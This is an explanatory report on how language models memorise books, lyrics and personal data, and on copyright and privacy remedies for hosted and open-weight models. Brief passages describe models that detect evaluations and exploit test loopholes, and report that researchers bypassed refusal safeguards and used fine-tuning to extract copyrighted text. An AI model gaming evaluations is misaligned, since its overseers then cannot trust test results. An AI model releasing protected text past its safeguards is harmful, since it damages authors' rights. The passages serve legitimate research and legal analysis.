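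P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, roughly one success in 200 attempts. For an even chance of producing the passage, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 0.986 (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). A model therefore has to give the correct tokens probabilities close to 1 to reproduce a passage reliably, and it rarely does so for text it has not memorised.

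Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they ran the test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, the most likely passage they report from these books had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion.

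Anyone who has the weights can compute these probabilities in a single pass, without generating the passage thousands of times, while a hosted service may show only the text of its answers. So releasing weights also makes it easier for authors to prove memorisation, much as naming datasets makes it easier for them to prove copying.

### Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used. They chose 100 books at random and picked the rest deliberately, including popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they tested a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, or about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then measured how much of the book lay inside passages that the model could reproduce with a given probability.

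The table gives some of the results for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | Book | Share of book reproducible with at least 1% probability | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
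| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine whether it is in the weights. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, which a defendant could fairly quote, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models probably memorise more of famous books because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, so the same sentences appear many times in the training data.

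How much a model memorises also depends on its developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for a DeepSeek model and 5.8% for a Qwen model of similar size. Larger models usually memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Meta models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size.

Someone extracting a novel in 50-token passages would need half the book to prompt the model for the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to get the whole Harry Potter novel out of Llama 3.1 70B in one run, using ordinary text-generation code and the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" as the prompt. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

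The study probably understates memorisation because its prompts were short. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens nearly 80%. But the researchers deliberately included popular books, so their sample is a poor guide to what share of all books a model has memorised.

### Closed models memorise books too

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract books from four hosted models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue the first Harry Potter novel, and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of it nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, having reproduced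 4%. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts yielded 10% or less.

Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, and neither covers Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. But they give no reason to think that closed models memorise less. Hosting a model lets a company block memorised text in its output, but in these tests the companies did not do so for two of the four models.

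Fine-tuning can make a chatbot output memorised text that it normally wouldn't, and this works on hosted models too. Researchers recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT this way. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Its experiments covered two closed models and an open-weight one, DeepSeek-V3.1.

Cooper rejects that headline figure. The measure counted any run of five matching words across 100 answers for each short excerpt, so a book of 300 excerpts would be compared with 30,000 answers. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that often repeated phrases from the book, and the study had no control test to show how many matches would occur by chance. Cooper has a stake in the dispute as a co-author of competing studies, but the objection to five-word matches is hard to answer. It matters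 beyond research because people preparing lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the paper. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, are real, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of memorised text.

### How the *Kadrey* evidence can also be right

Meta won *Kadrey* on the question of training. The evidence in the case was that no Llama model would produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. A few weeks before the ruling, Cooper and colleagues had published the first version of their study, which found that a Llama model had memorised whole novels.

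Most of the apparent conflict arises because the claims concern different books. The figure for *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% in every model, little better than chance. Results for most of the plaintiffs' other books were similar, so a judge who asked only about those books would have heard, correctly, that Llama could reproduce almost none of their text.

Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, is an exception, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Cooper and colleagues scored passages of exactly 50 tokens, so their result does not strictly contradict a limit of 50. But a model that can reproduce so many neighbouring passages could probably have produced a longer one, and a more thorough test might have changed the evidence for him.

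Authors therefore have to prove memorisation book by book. Cooper and colleagues think this makes class actions, in which one case decides the claims of thousands of authors, a poor fit for the issue. The requirement also favours famous authors, since they are mainly the ones who can show that their books are in the weights. Judge Chhabria expected machine-written books to do more harm to little-known writers, so the authors with most to lose get less protection.

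### The American view

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on AI training that whether weights infringe depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the particular work. If it has, the Office saw a strong argument that copying the weights copies the work, even if the person copying them had no part in the training. This test fits the measurements well, since under it Llama 3.1 70B could be a copy of *1984* but not of *Sandman Slim*. It would also mean that the translation company might infringe by downloading a file whose contents it cannot check.

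The Office's report doesn't bind judges, and American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is an infringing version of the books it was trained on. Even if a court accepted it, the developer could still plead fair use. Cooper and colleagues expect that defence to be harder for open-weight developers. Courts have been lenient about copies that a company makes and uses internally to create something new. When a company publishes its weights, the weights are the product, so the comparison with an internal copy is weaker.

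### GEMA's two victories in Munich

The Munich Regional Court has gone furthest in treating weights as copies. GEMA, a society that collects fees for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, without web search, and got them back, partly altered. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the judges considered the lyrics physically fixed in the model because a simple request could bring them out. GEMA did not have to find a separate record of each song in the weights.

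OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. The judges held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes when assembling training data, but not those that remain in the model afterwards. On the court's reading, a developer could honour every opt-out and still infringe if its model memorised a song whose owner never opted out.

The ruling is not final. The official text, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

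By then GEMA had won again, against Suno, an American company whose hosted service generates songs. On 31 July, Munich Regional Court I (2026) forbade Suno to store five songs and the chorus of a sixth in its models in Germany. GEMA's staff had entered the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Disco", and the service had generated music that the court found infringing. The prompts contained the lyrics but no melody or harmony, so only the music could show memorisation.

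GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, and four times for "Mambo No. 5", then chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. A song with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 176 attempts. Repeated prompting does not weaken the evidence of memorisation, since one long, exact match is enough. It matters more for deciding who is responsible for the output. In the OpenAI case, the court accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an infringing answer, but not to one who only asks a simple question.

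The Suno judgment also narrows the legal gap between hosting a model and releasing its weights. According to JUVE Patent, the court found that the songs were stored in models on servers in Germany. Moving the servers abroad might not be enough, because the court also forbade Suno to offer such a model to the public in Germany. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists offering the model as a separate infringement. If higher courts agree, the developer of an open-weight model would face the same order for offering it there, and each person in Germany who downloaded the file would make a further copy.

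The court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. But an MP3 player plays the whole song every time, while most models reproduce very little of most books. The comparison works for Llama and Harry Potter, where six tokens and some ordinary code were enough to extract the text, but it becomes less convincing as extraction takes more effort.

### Getty Images in London

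A week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claims during the trial after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had imported, possessed or dealt with an "infringing copy". Slaughter and May note that this kind of liability also requires knowing, or having reason to believe, that the article infringes.

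The judge dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The English and Munich courts had different evidence, although The Freelance, a newsletter for members of a journalists' union, describes their rulings as directly contradictory. GEMA showed that the model output its songs, whereas Getty, as Burges Salmon point out, never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works. An English judge might well decide differently if shown a model that reproduces a novel.

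Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because Stability AI would have infringed copyright if it had made the weights in the UK. Tobitt (2025) reported that the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, and that the judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications". Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

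If Getty wins, measurements of memorisation would matter much less in Britain. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that weights trained abroad on unlicensed works could then count as an infringing copy. That could include weights from which nobody can extract a picture.

Such a ruling would also mainly affect open releases. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion brings weights into the UK, since the web version runs on servers abroad. The hosted version would presumably not be covered, so a developer could avoid liability by not releasing its weights. British companies that use downloaded weights might also be liable if they had reason to believe the training was unlicensed.

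The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for Germany in the Hungarian publisher's case against Google, which the Munich judges referred to, unless it agrees with its adviser that the questions about training are hypothetical. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the adviser thought Google could be liable for infringing answers. That view concerns output, so it leaves open whether the weights are copies.

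### Should open-weight developers face the greater risk?

Cooper and colleagues see "no good policy reason" for copyright law to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones. Their evidence partly supports this, since Gemini and Grok had also memorised Harry Potter and ordinary users could get the text by asking. Few people would use a 70-billion-weight model to pirate a novel when pirate sites offer the same book in seconds, so a million downloads of Llama are very unlikely to mean a million lost sales.

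The best argument for treating open weights differently is that a hosting company can still filter memorised text or withdraw the model. By late November 2025, after Ahmed and colleagues had warned the companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application, though Anthropic may have retired it for unrelated reasons. Meta can't do either with the copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. This difference justifies asking more of open-weight developers before they publish, but not treating every download as a pirated book.

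Cooper and colleagues suggest that legislators might protect models from being declared unlawful copies, but doubt that this protection should cover every open-weight model. Developers who took steps known to increase memorisation, such as deliberately repeating particular books in the training data, would have a weaker claim to protection.

### What developers can do before release

People who download a model can leave out its filters, so an open-weight developer has to prevent infringing output mainly through training. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe one attempt in *TildeOpen LLM*. Their Latvian company, Tilde, trained an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on two trillion tokens in 34 European languages.

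To remove duplicates, the Tilde team dropped pages collected twice from the same address, cut repeated lines such as advertisements, and deleted paragraphs in which more than half of the five-word sequences had already appeared. If such paragraphs made up more than half of a document, they removed the whole document. The English collection was too large for the paragraph check, so they relied on the cleaning its original publishers had done. They checked French and German only within each source.

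They also limited repetition. Developers often show a model the same text several times when a language has little of it, as with Latvian and Irish. Earlier research had found that memorisation becomes more likely once a model has seen the same text three or four times, so the team stopped at an average of 2.5 times.

Finally, they tested 965 documents from the last part of the training data. They gave the model the first half of each document and scored how much its continuation overlapped with the real second half in words and characters. On average the continuations were clearly different from the originals. Only 51 documents scored above 45, the team's threshold for a closer look. Of these, 23 were collections of translated sentences, 13 were computer code and 6 were mathematics, all repetitive enough to produce high scores without memorisation.

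The other nine were ordinary texts. The English and French ones contained web-page boilerplate that the model repeated exactly, and four short ones only shared a subject with the model's version. The most instructive was an Estonian medical text that appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice more in the translation data, besides its translations into other languages. The model had therefore trained on it at least five times, double the intended limit, because the team applied the limit to each document and several documents contained the same text.

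These are sensible measures for a fairly small developer, and using half a document as the prompt makes the test demanding. But Cooper and colleagues also found a low average for Llama, and 965 documents are such a tiny sample of two trillion tokens that a random selection would very probably miss a novel the model had memorized. The score also covers the whole second half of a document, so a copied paragraph in a long article might barely raise it.

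A developer could also search for particular works, starting with the books, songs and articles that people copy most often. Cooper and colleagues ran just over 3,000 experiments in 394 days of computing on a single graphics chip, or about three hours each. At that rate, testing a thousand famous books on one model would take about 3,000 chip-hours. Tilde used 1.5 million chip-hours to train its model, so the search would have added around 0.2%, though this is a rough comparison because the chips differ. Publishers could supply the titles they were most worried about, which would also help a developer that does not want to keep pirated copies for testing.

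The results are most useful during training. If a checkpoint can already reproduce a novel, the developer can remove extra copies of the book from the remaining data or return to an earlier checkpoint. After training, the developer might have to choose between retraining and releasing a model it knows contains the book.

Private information needs a stricter test than novels do. A woman's name, her town and her diagnosis fit into about fifteen tokens, so a test that ignores matches shorter than 50 would miss them. Before training, the Tilde team replaced email addresses, phone numbers, bank details and national identity numbers with invented ones. Software can recognise a phone number by its format, but is much worse at recognising that a forum post describes an identifiable person's illness. Leaving patients' forums out of the training data would protect her more reliably than checking the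 weights for her details.

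## What can be corrected once weights are public?

A developer can leave a patients' forum out of the training data only if somebody thinks of it before training. Many complaints arrive after people have started using the model. For example, a newspaper adds an opt-out to its website, a woman finds that the model repeats details of her illness, or a researcher discovers illegal pictures in a dataset. A company that hosts its model can then change what every customer gets, while a developer that published the weights can only change its own copy and ask everyone else to do the same.

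### Four requests

Suppose two companies train identical models on the same data. One sells access through its own servers, and the other publishes the weights.

| Request | Hosted model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper opts out after training | The company leaves the articles out of the next model, blocks long quotations in the meantime, and retires the old model when the new one is ready. | The developer leaves the articles out of the next model. People can go on using the old one. |
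| A woman asks for her personal data to be erased | The company blocks answers about her for all users and removes her data when it next retrains. | The developer publishes a corrected version and asks people to switch. Old copies keep whatever they retained about her. |
| A court orders the developer to destroy the model | The company deletes the weights and the service ends. | The developer deletes its copy, and hosting sites can remove theirs. Downloaded copies still work. |
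| Researchers find illegal images in the dataset | The company can switch the model off while it cleans the data and trains a new one. | The developer can clean the data and withdraw the model from hosting sites. Downloaded copies, and models that others built on them, remain. |

After release, a developer can still publish a corrected version, ask the main hosting sites to take the old one down, and tell users what was wrong. But none of this changes the copies people have already saved. The developer cannot switch those copies off, filter their answers, or confirm that people have deleted them.

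Public weights make the least difference in the late opt-out case, because the newspaper mainly wants developers to leave its articles out of the next crawl and the next model. Either company can do that, and the Apertus team went further by applying new opt-outs to old web data. But an old model can stay in use longer if its weights are public, because a business that has spent months fine-tuning a downloaded copy has a good reason not to switch and redo that work.

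### Personal data "absorbed" in the weights

The woman's request is harder, because it depends partly on whether the weights contain anything about her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered this question at the Irish regulator's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because details about people can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal them.

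A developer can still argue that its model is anonymous, which would put the model itself outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The developer has to show that the chance of obtaining a person's data is insignificant, whether by querying the model or by extracting the data directly from the weights. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

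This test is harder for a released model to pass. The EDPB would let regulators expect more testing of a model open to an unknown number of people, using unknown methods, than of one that only a company's employees can reach. A hosted chatbot with millions of users falls somewhere in between. The EDPB also notes that measures that block a model's output may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. A filter may therefore help the owner of a hosted model pass, but it does little for a developer that publishes the weights.

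The EDPB also considered whether developers may use personal data for training at all. Developers that collect data from the web usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent. They must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Safeguards can tip that balance in the developer's favor. The EDPB's examples include waiting a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object, and leaving out websites on especially sensitive subjects, which would likely include patients' forums.

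Health information also has stricter rules, which the EDPB mentions but does not analyse. The EU's Court of Justice has held that if data are collected together and cannot be separated, and even one item is sensitive, the law prohibits processing any of them unless an exception applies. Read literally, this would threaten almost every model trained on web pages, whether or not its developer released the weights.

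On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training. They took into account that the posts were already public, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, and that users could object or make their posts private. Meta also said the data would not include identifiers such as users' names and email addresses.

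Users could act on these safeguards before training started. The woman on the patients' forum had no account with the developer that copied her post, so it could not use an app to notify her or let her object. The ruling is much weaker support for a developer that scraped her post, and its reasoning suggests that a chance to object matters most while there is still time to leave the data out.

### Credit and blame for open release

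France's privacy regulator, CNIL, has addressed open release more directly, and it counts release both for and against the developer. According to CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026), an open-source model can bring significant benefits to research, education and the public, provided that the developer has put sufficient safeguards in place. Greater benefits strengthen the developer's claim to use personal data. This supports Zuckerberg's case for open models more directly than any other European data protection guidance does.

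But CNIL also lists, among the risks a developer has to weigh, the difficulty of passing on people's requests once a dataset or model is openly available. Another risk is reuse, and CNIL gives the example of an open-source model for sorting images that somebody later uses to classify people by sexual orientation, which nobody whose photograph was in the training data could have expected.

How much credit a developer gets also depends on its motives. In CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), a response to 62 submissions from companies, researchers and others, the regulator wrote that a purely commercial interest cannot weigh as much as one that serves society more widely. An open release by a university would therefore count for more than a release that mainly helps a company sell something else. After reading the submissions, CNIL also put aside the guidance sheet on open release it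 had drafted for the consultation and promised a fuller one setting out the conditions.

### How an erasure request travels

The woman's first difficulty is proving that the model retained her details. A developer usually cannot search the weights for a person, and CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) lets it ask her for help, such as prompts that bring out her information. She would have to question the model about her own illness and send the developer the answers. If the developer still has the training data, it can look for her post there first.

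CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, and lets a developer handle several requests in one retraining run. The developer should answer each request within a month, or three if the case is complex. If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the output instead, as long as people cannot get around the filter.

That condition creates a problem for released models. CNIL noted in *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* (2024) that people can remove filters from an open model, so the developer may have to retrain it and publish a new version. Filtering, which makes erasure affordable for a hosting company, is therefore largely unavailable. If CNIL insisted on retraining, releasing the weights would increase the developer's obligations. If it accepted that retraining cost too much, the woman could be left with no effective remedy against the released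 model, though she would have had one against a hosted version.

After a developer retrains a model, the correction still has to reach people who hold the old weights. CNIL wants the developer to tell them about it, encourage them to delete earlier versions and, if necessary, require them by contract to update. The Swiss AI Initiative only advises Apertus users to download an output filter every six months and apply it themselves. The filter contains digital fingerprints that reflect deletion requests, and it does not change the weights.

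A developer can notify people who downloaded its model only if it knows who they are. CNIL suggested collecting contact details before a download, as Meta did with Llama, but acknowledged that this goes against the spirit of open source. Under the AI Act, a developer that demands personal data can also lose the open-source waiver unless it uses the data strictly for security. A licence clause requiring people to install corrected versions might put the waiver at risk too, though the developer could argue that the clause protects fundamental rights. Legislators could state that developers may collect contact details to send corrections, and require people to install them, without losing the waiver.

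CNIL has also built Genmod, a tool described in its *AI* (2026), which uses public records on Hugging Face to map how models derive from one another and updates the map every week. People fine-tune a released model, combine it with others and publish the result, so one model can have many descendants. If a model memorised personal data, the map can help people find later models that may also have retained it.

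That makes a regulator's work easier, but showing that one model was derived from another does not prove that the data survived, and models that companies keep on their own machines will usually be missing from Hugging Face's public records. CNIL's 2024 analysis also left open whether the GDPR's exception for purely personal activities covers volunteers who contribute to open-source projects. If it does, some people with an old copy may have no GDPR obligations to the woman.

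Businesses are easier to reach. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still holds personal data, the EDPB expects a company that deploys it to have made an appropriate check on whether the training was lawful. The translation company could not claim it didn't know if a regulator or court had already ruled against the developer. Its check should be more thorough when its use of the model poses a greater risk to the people in the data. A ruling against the developer can therefore make it legally risky for businesses to use copies of the weights they already have, even though nobody can delete those copies remotely.

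This pressure works only if the model contains personal data. The EDPB reasoned that unlawful data collection should not affect the later use of a truly anonymous model. The developer could still face a fine for what it did during training.

### An order to destroy the model

According to the EDPB, European privacy regulators may not only ask for a correction but also fine a developer, restrict its use of the data for a time, or order it to erase part of a dataset. If erasing only part is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. They must consider how serious the offence was, how much personal data the developer used and whether a lesser measure, such as retraining, would repair the harm.

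In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built with its customers' pictures. The remedy fitted the case because Everalbum could delete the models.

A court could order Meta to delete its copies of Llama 3.1 70B and stop distributing the model, and might extend the order to Hugging Face. The order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Ordering every holder to delete theirs would require first finding them, in many countries with different laws.

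The order could also take the model away from a law-abiding hospital that gave its name when downloading it, while an anonymous user kept it. The threat of destruction can still deter a developer before release, because the developer might lose the model its own products depend on. But destruction works as a remedy almost exclusively for hosted models.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-documented attempt to correct a released model involves LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion image links used in training Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers had compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and used software to analyse the images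 themselves.

Fewer than one entry in 1.5 million on the list was suspect, too few for anyone to find by browsing. LAION withdrew the list, together with an earlier one of 400 million pictures, and said it would check both before republishing them. But developers who had used the addresses on the lists to download pictures for training might have illegal images on their machines.

The effect on the models is less certain. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford researchers wrote that the images did not necessarily have a drastic influence on what a model could produce, because it could combine concepts it had learned separately. They thought some influence was likely, and worried that repeated images could reinforce pictures of particular victims. Cleaning the data would therefore have protected those victims, but would not on its own have stopped people from generating abusive images.

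Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or work with intermediaries to clean it. They also wanted legitimate sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. One of the researchers, David Thiel, singled out Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography.

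LAION took eight months to repair the list, publishing a clean version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. People who held the old list could compare the two and delete the removed entries from their own collections.

The models were harder to deal with. Thiel praised the new list but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. He had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway developed that model, version 1.5, with funding from Stability AI, and both Hugging Face and Civitai had been hosting it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Runway removed it from Hugging Face on 29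 August 2024, the day before ABC News published its report.

Runway called the takedown a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. Whatever Runway's motives, that explanation gave people who had the file no reason to delete it. People unconnected with Runway soon put the same weights back on Hugging Face. Copies that users had saved kept working, as did the many models they had built on version 1.5. The takedown removed the official source and probably inconvenienced people whose software downloaded the model from there automatically, but the model stayed in circulation.

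Midjourney and Google, which kept the weights of their LAION-trained image generators private, could have replaced those models without anyone else's cooperation, but outsiders would have had difficulty checking whether they did. The Stanford researchers found the images because LAION had published its list, and nobody outside a closed developer can run the same check on a private collection. The case therefore supports publishing data, or at least opening it to inspection, and being more cautious about publishing weights.

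### Leaving dangerous material out

Whoever holds a model's weights can undo safeguards added after training, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removing text relevant to biological weapons from the data for some of them. A list of terms flagged suspicious documents, which a second program could then examine more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

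The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. Teaching them the missing material remained difficult even after further training on 300 million tokens of related text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when the researchers supplied it alongside a question, so a model with a search tool might find and use what its developer left out.

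These models had about one four-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. Moonshot has since tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing cyberattack material from its training lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

Filtering therefore removed some of the model's hacking skill, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming ability, which a developer won't want to remove. If so, filtering would work better on the kinds of weapons knowledge that are confined to a fairly small body of specialist text. Moonshot's scores also don't measure how quickly a downloader could restore the missing skill.

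Keeping material out of the training data also helps open-weight developers because it does not depend on the model behaving normally during a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release testing has become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A hosting company that misses a dangerous ability can restrict the model once it notices, but an open-weight developer has to address the ability before publication.

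### Who pays for the checks?

These points make a strong case for stricter checks before release. The main objection is that the cost would fall on small developers, including universities and volunteers who give their models away. If they stopped publishing, most open models would come from companies such as Meta and Moonshot, and the public would lose the developers who disclose the most about their data.

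Özcan and colleagues partly answer this with a tiered approach, in which the evidence a developer needs before release depends on the risk. They point out that some of the ten most-downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule would make little sense. A small translation model doesn't need the biological-weapons testing that a leading model does.

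A model's size is a poor guide to the risks in its training data, though. A small image generator can train on illegal pictures, and a small language model can retain a person's diagnosis. All developers therefore need to do some basic screening, but much of it takes few resources. Child-protection organisations already maintain fingerprints of known abuse images, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used under 1% of the compute needed for training, and the EDPB's suggested pause before training mainly takes time. Many teams can also use the same cleaned dataset, as with Re-LAION-5B, so governments could pay for the cleaning once.

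Audits and legal paperwork are a heavier burden on small developers, because they cost a university about as much as they cost Meta. Legislators could reasonably require them only for the most capable models, or pay for them. Excusing small developers from screening training data would be harder to defend, since they are the least able to retrain a model when someone finds a mistake.

### Can closed models really be corrected?

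The second reply is that hosting companies cannot fully correct their models either. There is no established method for finding and removing everything a model has memorised about one person, and researchers are still working on such "unlearning". CNIL gives the example of a celebrity or politician who asks to be removed from a large language model. It says the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much, and that reasoning does not depend on whether the weights are public. But in another example, where a model built for insurers includes a person's insurance settlement in its answers, CNIL expects the developer to find a solution.

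Hosting companies also don't always use the control they have, as the Harry Potter tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 showed. When a company says it has deleted a dataset or a model, outsiders usually can't check, but anyone can download a corrected open model and test it.

This reply is strong in the newspaper's case. If its articles helped to train a model before it opted out, their influence remains in both the open and closed versions until somebody retrains them, and a filter that blocks quotations does not remove it. A law requiring only open-weight developers to undo past training would treat two similar cases differently.

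It works much less well for the woman, who mainly wants strangers not to learn about her illness. A hosting company can block answers about her within days, even if her details remain in the weights, and it can retire the model if the filter fails. An open-weight developer can release a corrected version, but the people most interested in her details have no reason to install it. To give her comparable protection, the developer has to find and remove her post before it releases the weights.
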